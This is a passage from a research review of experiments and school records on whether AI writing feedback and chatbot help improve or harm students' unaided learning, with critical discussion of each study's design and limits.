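### Short courses and narrow tests

Other trials with L2 learners have produced conflicting results. *Examining the Efficacy of ChatGPT and Human-Derived Corrective Feedback* (Al Mahmud, 2026) found that Saudi students corrected by ChatGPT did better on a later test than those corrected by a person, although the human corrections identified errors slightly more accurately. *From teachers to chatbots* (2026), by contrast, reports that students corrected by a teacher did better on delayed tests.

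The second study attributes the teacher's advantage to trust. Students seem to have trusted the teacher more because of the personal and technical support they received. If so, trust and learning can go together, because a student who believes a correction may be more willing to study it. But the evidence for this explanation is qualitative, and the teacher's support may have helped students whether or not they trusted the corrections.

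Truscott's objection to tests that resemble the practice also applies to some of these trials. In *Direct vs. Reformulation Feedback through ChatGPT on EFL Learners’ Writings* (2025), 27 university students revised an essay with ChatGPT's feedback, then revised it again two weeks later without help, so the second revision tested only their memory of the corrections to that essay.

*A stage-specific affordance model of ChatGPT deployment in EFL writing* compared 84 students in three classes at a university in the Gulf. One class used ChatGPT to brainstorm before writing, another used it for corrections after writing, and the third had conventional lessons. The brainstorming class did better than the correction class on organisation and on answering the question, while the correction class did better on grammar and vocabulary. Both scored higher than the third class on every criterion. This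 suggests that students benefit in the areas where ChatGPT helps them, so a trial that scored only grammar would have missed the advantages of brainstorming. But each method was used in only one class, so a better teacher or keener students could also explain the results.

Many of these trials are also too small to detect a realistic amount of learning. Brown's team found an average effect of 0.34 when teachers corrected every error. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 270 students to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Adjusting for earlier test scores lowers that number, but a trial with 27 or 84 students could easily miss the effect.

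Even the longer trials lasted only weeks, while many students now use AI throughout a degree. The trials are also weak evidence of how students use AI on their own. Luo and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of second-language writing and excluded those in which students used AI without support from a course. In most of the studies they included, a teacher guided how students used AI. Learners still reported relying too heavily on it and developing few higher-order skills.

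About half of the students in the English course that Coyne and colleagues studied never opened the AI's grammar feedback. Students viewed 19,470 of the 144,790 comments the system generated, or about 13%. A trial that requires everyone to read the feedback may therefore find a larger effect than a school would get by simply making it available.

### Results for weaker writers

Few trials report separate results for weaker writers. One exception is *AI vs. teacher feedback on EFL argumentative writing* (Alnemrat, Aldamen and colleagues, 2025), which compared Jordanian university students at two levels of English. The abstract lists 60 students, but the methods and results describe 120, in four groups of 30.

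The students had 45 minutes to write an essay on whether university should be free. Half then received handwritten comments from their teacher, while the others used GPT-4, prompted to act as a mentor. It asked about their goals, pointed out strengths and weaknesses, and guided them through revising without rewriting the text. All the students had a week to revise.

| Feedback | Level of English | First draft, out of 25 | Revised draft | Gain |
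|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Lower | 12.5 | 18.1 | 5.6 |
| Teacher | Lower | 12.4 | 17.4 | 5.0 |
| AI | Higher | 17.2 | 20.4 | 3.2 |
| Teacher | Higher | 17.2 | 20.4 | 3.2 |

The weaker students improved their drafts more, whichever feedback they received. This fits the prediction that novices gain more from good advice. The trial found no significant evidence that AI feedback suited one level better than the other, but with 30 students in each group, it could have missed a difference of a point or two.

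The weaker students' first drafts also had more room for improvement. No group revised without feedback, so we can't tell how much of the five-point gain came from the comments and how much from having a week to improve an essay written in 45 minutes.

The marking was not very reliable either. A second rater marked a sample of the essays, and the two raters' scores differed by more than two points on average, which is much larger than the difference between AI and teacher feedback. Alnemrat and colleagues also did not record how students used the feedback, and their final measure was the revised essay. The trial therefore shows that weaker students can produce much better drafts with AI feedback, but not that they learned more.

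An average can hide what happens to weaker students, but counting those who improved can mislead too. No More Marking's *Is AI feedback true but useless?*, a blog post by a company that provides writing assessments, reports that pupils in one project improved by about 0.2 on average. Only 64% scored higher on the second assessment, and the rest did worse. Those lower scores don't show that the feedback harmed a third of the pupils, because scores vary from one piece of writing to the next. If every pupil had truly improved by 0.2, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85, about 64% would still have scored higher the second time.

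Researchers would need to compare low scorers who received AI feedback with equally low scorers who did not. Comparing the gains of high and low scorers would not solve the problem, because pupils who do unusually badly on one essay tend to do better on the next, even without feedback.

Ates checked whether results differed by feedback literacy, which is students' ability to understand, judge and use feedback. A questionnaire measured it at the start of the course. On the new argument, receiving AI feedback without first assessing their own drafts hurt students with low feedback literacy more. If this result holds up, the students least able to judge feedback would gain the most from thinking about their work before seeing the feedback. But Ates had not planned this analysis in advance, and it was the only significant result among at least six similar tests. If the tests were independent,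 the chance of getting at least one such result by luck would be about one in four.

Weaker students may also use AI feedback less. In Coyne's study, among students who opened the feedback, those at the lowest level viewed an average of about 3.3 comments per draft, compared with 6.6 at B1 and 8.0 at B2. The system supplied corrections, but students had to type the changes themselves, which may have discouraged some weaker students.

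Meyer told The Hechinger Report that giving AI tools to very weak writers, or to young children who have not yet learned basic writing skills, "could be a real problem". The trials with older students provide little evidence on this. Even the weaker group in Jordan had studied English at university for at least four years and could write an argumentative essay before getting any help.

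## Tests of unaided performance after AI use

Few of the classroom trials tested how well students could write once they no longer had AI. Psychologists and economists have run larger experiments that test people after taking the AI away, but mostly on tasks other than writing in a second language.

Suppose Sofia scores 80 on an essay with a chatbot's help and 60 on the next one without it. The drop shows that the chatbot was useful, but not that using it harmed her, because she might have scored only 55 if she had never used it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates the immediate drop in performance from losing a tool from the effect of having used it. To measure the effect of past use, researchers have to compare people who used the tool with people who spent the time another way, and the result depends on what the comparison group did.

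### Cover letters and an AI editor

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that AI can teach writing. It reports three online experiments with more than 7,000 adults. Participants spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter, then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. Most then practised on another letter, some of them with an AI editor that instantly rewrote a text to follow the five principles. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI.

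The table shows how people who had practised with AI did on the final letter. Positive effects favour AI. The last column comes from readers who saw pairs of letters and chose the applicant they would rather interview.

| Compared with people who | Effect in the same session | Effect a day later | Chosen for interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised alone (2,238 people in the experiment) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 54% v 50% |
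| Did not practise (same experiment) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 54% v 47% |
| Had feedback from professional editors (2,997 people) | 0.20 | Not tested | 51% v 51% |
| Searched Google for tips and examples (same experiment) | 0.46 | Not tested | 51% v 47% |
| Practised alone (2,003 people) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 51% v 47% |
| Only looked at an AI revision (same experiment) | About 0 | About 0 | 51% v 52% |

In the first experiment, people with the AI editor spent slightly less time practising than those who worked alone, typed about a quarter as much and reported less effort. They still wrote better letters when tested without the editor. An effect of 0.38 means that the average person who had practised with AI did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. People who practised alone seem to have learned almost nothing, since a day later they did no better than people who had not practised.

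People who only looked at an AI revision learned just as much as people who used the AI editor, even though they could not edit the letter and spent over two minutes less on this stage. Lira and colleagues conclude that the AI taught by example. This fits the theory of worked examples, especially since everyone had just had a lesson on the principles that the revised letter illustrated.

People who had used AI scored higher on the final test than those who had worked with human editors, but readers were equally likely to interview applicants from either group. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience and gave each of their participants comments and a rewritten letter. The scores may overstate the AI's advantage because they measured how closely a letter followed the five principles, which the AI editor had been built to apply. A human editor might improve a letter in ways that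 the scores didn't reward.

GPT-4o did the scoring, which is a smaller concern because its scores agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Scoring by Claude gave similar results.

Truscott's objection to tests that resemble the practice applies here too. Participants practised on one cover letter and wrote another for the test, so we don't know whether they would write a better report or complaint. They also used the AI editor only once.

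Lira and colleagues found that the benefit did not differ significantly by starting skill, education or experience with AI. But their measure of starting skill came from two minutes of editing, and about three quarters of the participants had degrees. The experiments were also not designed to compare L2 writers with native speakers. A beginner in English might struggle to learn from a rewritten letter without knowing which changes corrected errors and which were stylistic.

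People were poor judges of what they had learned. Those who had used the AI editor or seen its revision did not think they had learned more than those who practised alone. When Lira and colleagues described the first experiment to 150 other people, 65% expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI.

### Learning a subject by writing about it

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested students' unaided writing a week after an essay task in which some could use AI. For that task, 211 undergraduates at an American college had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an analytical essay on it. One randomly chosen group could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open on their computers. The other group could search the web and use the library, but not AI.

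Everyone took a short test without help straight afterwards. Students who had been allowed AI got about 63% of the questions right, compared with 56% for the others. About a week later, they still scored 5.1 percentage points higher on a longer test. Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of that gain.

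In the second session, the students also wrote a new essay on the same topic without AI. Those who had used AI the week before scored higher for style and clarity (0.30) and for relevance to the question (0.26). Their scores for accuracy, evidence and organisation and their overall rating (0.20, *p* = 0.143) were also higher, but not significantly. Students who understand gene editing better can also write about it more clearly, so the higher scores aren't necessarily evidence that AI improved their writing in general.

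Contractor and Reyes read students' chats to see how they had used the AI. About half of the users had mainly worked with it, for instance by asking for explanations, and about a third had mainly had it do the work. In the first session, having AI do the work raised the quality of students' essays by 0.54, but a week later this advantage was gone. The students who had worked with AI kept a small advantage of 0.22, which was not statistically significant.

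This difference is only weak evidence for the common and plausible interpretation that students learn when they ask for explanations but not when they ask for drafts. On the knowledge test a week later, the estimated benefit was 0.29 for students who had worked with the AI and 0.19 for those who had handed the work over to it, and neither estimate was statistically significant. Students also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic.

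### Experiments that found harm

The best-known evidence of harm comes from mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group practised with an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version with teacher input that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only traditional resources.

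The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, but when they took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. This difference is relative, so if students without AI averaged 50 points, students who had used the chatbot would average about 41.5. Contractor and Reyes give the effect as −0.19 standard deviations.

The guided version raised practice scores by 127%. Students who had used it did about as well on the exam as students without AI, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The hints therefore avoided most of the harm but did not produce a detectable gain in learning.

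*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in adults. Participants worked on a series of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers used skipping to measure how readily people gave up.

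| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they instead excluded people based on a test taken before the practice, and the difference shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

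The reading experiment is closer to writing, and its effect was larger. Participants answered practice questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. They had the AI for only five questions, so they probably had not lost any ability to read. They may instead have been less willing to concentrate. Payment did not depend on correct answers, and someone who has just had instant answers may see little point in studying a passage.

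But giving up doesn't explain the whole difference. In the second fractions experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others.

In that experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People who had access to the AI but said they had not used it solved 89%, while the comparison group solved 77%. Both had worked without AI, so the difference must come mainly from who chose not to use it. Selection could also explain some of the difference between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

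### Essay revision and peer feedback

The evidence of harm is weaker for writing. In *Beware of metacognitive laziness*, Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) asked 117 university students to revise an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a set of writing tools, or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but did not differ significantly from the others in how much they learned about the topic or how well they could apply that knowledge. Fan and colleagues worry that students left the planning and checking of their work to ChatGPT.

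This result shows that students can write better essays without learning more, as in the economics course where AI helped teaching assistants comment on drafts. It does not show that ChatGPT made students learn less. Fan and colleagues tested students' knowledge of the topic, not their ability to write another essay.

A smaller experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues has a similar limit. They asked 54 undergraduates to write essays with AI, with Google or with neither. Students who had used AI were less likely to be able to quote a sentence from their own essay immediately afterwards, but the researchers did not test how well these students wrote without AI.

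Ali Darvishi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, tested whether students kept up a habit after software stopped prompting it. The 1,625 students, on ten courses, wrote feedback on each other's work. For four weeks, software prompted them to improve comments that were too general or lacked detail. The software then stopped prompting some of them, and their feedback became worse than that of students who still had the prompts. A checklist helped students who had lost the prompts, but not as much as the prompts had.

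Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students relied on the prompts instead of learning from them. But all the students had the prompts at first, so the experiment had no comparison group that had never used them. The students who lost the prompts might still have written better feedback than they would have without those four weeks of prompts. In Trattner's terms, the experiment shows how performance drops when a tool is removed, but not whether using the tool left students worse off.

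### Programming and puzzles

Results from programming studies are mixed. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found that software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse when tested without it. But Contractor and Reyes cite an earlier study by Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which learners who had used AI were better at modifying code a week later, with an effect size of 0.41.

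Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 adults logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order. A solved puzzle earned one point. In the middle part of the experiment, some people could press a button to reveal the correct position of one object, losing either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point per press. People used the button more often when the deduction was smaller. They later solved puzzles as accurately as people who had never had help, but took about 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92.

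The average gain in correct answers per minute was also smallest for people offered cheap help, but the difference from people without help was not statistically significant. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but they chose to do so and may have improved more because they were keener to learn.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with random groups differed in what the AI provided and when the test took place.

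| Task | What the AI provided | When the test took place | Result compared with working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | A complete revision | Same session and a day later | Better |
| Essay on a new topic | Whatever students asked for | Same session and a week later | Better |
| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot | Answers or explanations on request | Same session | Worse |
| School mathematics, guided tutor | Hints | Same session | About the same |
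| Fractions and reading | Answers or explanations on request | Immediately | Worse |
| Logic puzzles | Part of the answer | Same session | As accurate, but slower with cheap help |

People learn less from a final answer than from an example that shows how to reach it. A writer who compares a wordy sentence with the AI editor's shorter version can see how the editor applied the principle, whereas the answer to a fraction problem contains no steps. Worked solutions can teach mathematics in the same way. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who received ChatGPT's help gained 17%, compared with about 2% for those with no help.

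A grammar correction is somewhere between the revised letter and the bare answer. Lira's participants already knew the principles, so their results better support explaining a rule before showing corrections than showing corrections alone.

The effect of AI also depends on how much people would have learned without it. Practising cover letters without AI taught people almost nothing, so the AI editor could improve on that by teaching only a little. By contrast, people who solved the logic puzzles without AI nearly doubled the number of objects they placed correctly per minute, so those who pressed a button for help missed useful practice.

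Relying on AI may deprive L2 writers of useful practice in some tasks but not others. In the large Dutch experiment, extra writing improved pupils' accuracy less than corrections did. A learner who would otherwise keep leaving out "a" and "the" may therefore lose little by having AI correct the mistakes. But a learner who could work out how to organise an argument gives up practice they might have learned from if they ask a chatbot to do it.

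Lira and colleagues cite research in which people learned more when they tried a task before using AI than when they used AI first. This fits the benefit of self-assessment in Ates's trial. But the people who only looked at a revised cover letter learned from it without having tried to improve that letter themselves. So trying first may help without being necessary, at least for simple principles of style.

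Skills also differ in how much practice they need. People can remember to cut unnecessary words after one lesson and apply the idea consciously, but using articles correctly while trying to make a complicated point takes much more practice. The cover-letter experiments provide good evidence about the first kind of learning, but little evidence about whether AI can help people write accurate English without stopping to think about grammar.

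The timing of the test may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after unexpectedly taking away their AI, so some of the harm might have been a temporary loss of patience. But timing can't explain everything, since Lira and colleagues' participants did better both immediately and a day later. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse after a delay. Pay may also explain part of the disagreement, because Lira and colleagues paid for good performance on the final test, whereas Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same.

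### Who keeps the gains

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Argentina that compared adults with different amounts of education. The 1,174 participants had to read an email from their boss, study several sources of information and write a reply that identified the cause of a workplace problem and proposed a solution. A random half could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

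The less educated participants had finished secondary school but completed less than half of a further degree. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With AI, both groups wrote much better replies and the gap fell to 0.14. This fits the prediction that novices gain more from good advice.

Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Among less educated people, those who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.17. Among the more educated, the gain was 0.07, which was not significant, and neither was the difference between the two gains. The more educated AI users were again clearly ahead of the less educated ones, by 0.20.

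AI therefore narrowed the gap much more while people were using it than afterwards. Cruces and colleagues call the remaining gain "carry-over" rather than learning, because the questions were about the problem people had just worked on. Someone who remembered the assistant's diagnosis could do well without getting better at diagnosing problems.

Among people who asked the AI for a lot of help, those who spent longer on the task wrote no better replies than those who finished quickly, but they scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later questions. This fits the idea that people can produce good work with AI without learning much from it. However, the people who took longer may have been more careful, and might have remembered more anyway.

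Other studies differ on who benefits. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students in the lowest quarter for grades or admissions test scores gained almost nothing on the first test (0.05 and 0.06), while the benefit in the higher quarters reached 0.40. However, each quarter would have had only about 26 students with AI and 26 without, too few for a reliable estimate. Lira and colleagues had much larger groups and found that the benefit did not differ significantly by starting skill.

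None of these studies directly tests low proficiency in a second language. Cruces and colleagues grouped people by education, and Contractor and Reyes grouped them by academic performance. About a quarter of Contractor and Reyes's students came from abroad, and the benefit did not vary systematically by nationality. However, international students at a selective American college may have excellent English.

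### Counting the studies

In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), the economist David Deming describes reading 75 studies of AI in education, most of them randomised trials. He classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He had been pessimistic at the start of the year, when he could find only a few good studies, and became more hopeful after reading the new ones.

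A count like this ignores the size of each experiment and the size of the benefit it found. It also combines very different uses of AI. One of the positive trials tested a guided mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone, which is little evidence about what happens when someone asks a chatbot to rewrite an essay. Deming thinks AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for students who do their own thinking first, but harmful when it thinks and writes for them.

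Researchers may also be less likely to publish disappointing results. To check, Deming looked at 14 studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. Nine of them (64%) were positive, almost the same share as among all 75 studies (65%). But with only 14 studies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Researchers can also register a study and never release its results, and Deming could count only studies whose results were available to him.

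*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a much larger and less reassuring analysis, combined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong signs of publication bias. Adjusting for this bias reduced the average effect to 0.20, about a third of its original size. Individual studies varied so widely that a new one could plausibly find a large harm or a large benefit. Contractor and Reyes found a similar average of 0.18 across 13 randomised experiments.

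A review of research on AI in schools by Walker, Fesler and colleagues found more favourable evidence for using AI to understand new material than for having it produce work, though neither use consistently improved learning. An average effect of about 0.2 is therefore a poor guide for an individual writer, who may ask AI for explanations one day and a finished paragraph the next.

### Records of ordinary use

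Experiments usually last an hour or a few weeks, and researchers decide which tool people use. School records can show what happens when students use AI as they like for years.

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), Strömberg, Lei and Wu studied 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China. They combined 30 months of homework and exam scores with students' survey answers about when they had started using generative AI. They compared the change in each student's scores after starting to use AI with the change over the same period among students who never started.

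Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. Their scores in monthly exams, which they took without AI, had fallen by 20%. Exam scores fell by 17% in English, which these students learn as a foreign language, and by 9% in Chinese. These scores cover the whole subject, so they don't show how much students' writing changed.

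The losses were largest among students who seemed to have AI do their homework. About 81% of AI users finished their homework much faster than even the fastest students without AI, got high marks for it and did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students had only small losses. High-achieving students also lost more than lower-achieving students.

The main weakness of these records is that students chose whether and when to use AI. Suppose Jun loses interest in school in October and starts using a chatbot to finish his homework quickly. His exam scores would have fallen anyway, but a comparison with students who never used AI would make the chatbot look like the cause. Strömberg and colleagues found that users and non-users had similar scores beforehand, but this does not rule out the problem, because Jun's scores might have looked like everyone else's until October.

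They reply that students must also have lost interest in school in 2022 and 2023, when few used AI, so scores should have fallen then too. But the scores of only five students who were not using AI fell by more than 20% over six months. So loss of interest is unlikely to explain the whole effect, although it could have made the effect look larger.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The 20% fall amounts to 1.4 standard deviations, while the 17% fall in Bastani's experiment amounts to 0.19. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging scores across subjects reduces the variation between students, and that the effect is about half as large within a single subject. That is still more than three times Bastani's figure. Months of skipped homework could do more damage than a few practice sessions, but effects this large are rare in education, and researchers should check whether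 the result holds elsewhere.

The results for entrance exams are less certain. AI users scored about 7% lower on average than expected from their earlier results. Strömberg and colleagues also report losses of 18% and 24%, but these apply to students who had used AI for at least two years. Very few students started that early, and they may have differed from those who started later.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compared two kinds of problem on ALEKS, an American mathematics platform, rather than comparing students who chose to use AI with students who didn't. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but getting help with a graph they have to move on the screen is harder. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems. There was no such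 change when students worked under supervision.

In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 70% of word problems right, a fall of that size would take them to about 64%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see who had used AI, so something else that affected word problems more than graph problems could have contributed. Several of them work for McGraw Hill, which makes ALEKS.

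Most of this research concerns students who may have failed to learn a skill, but people who already have one might also lose it. Trattner describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. To find out whether experienced writers lose skill, researchers would need to test their unaided writing before they start using AI and again much later, and compare them with similar writers who continued to work without it.
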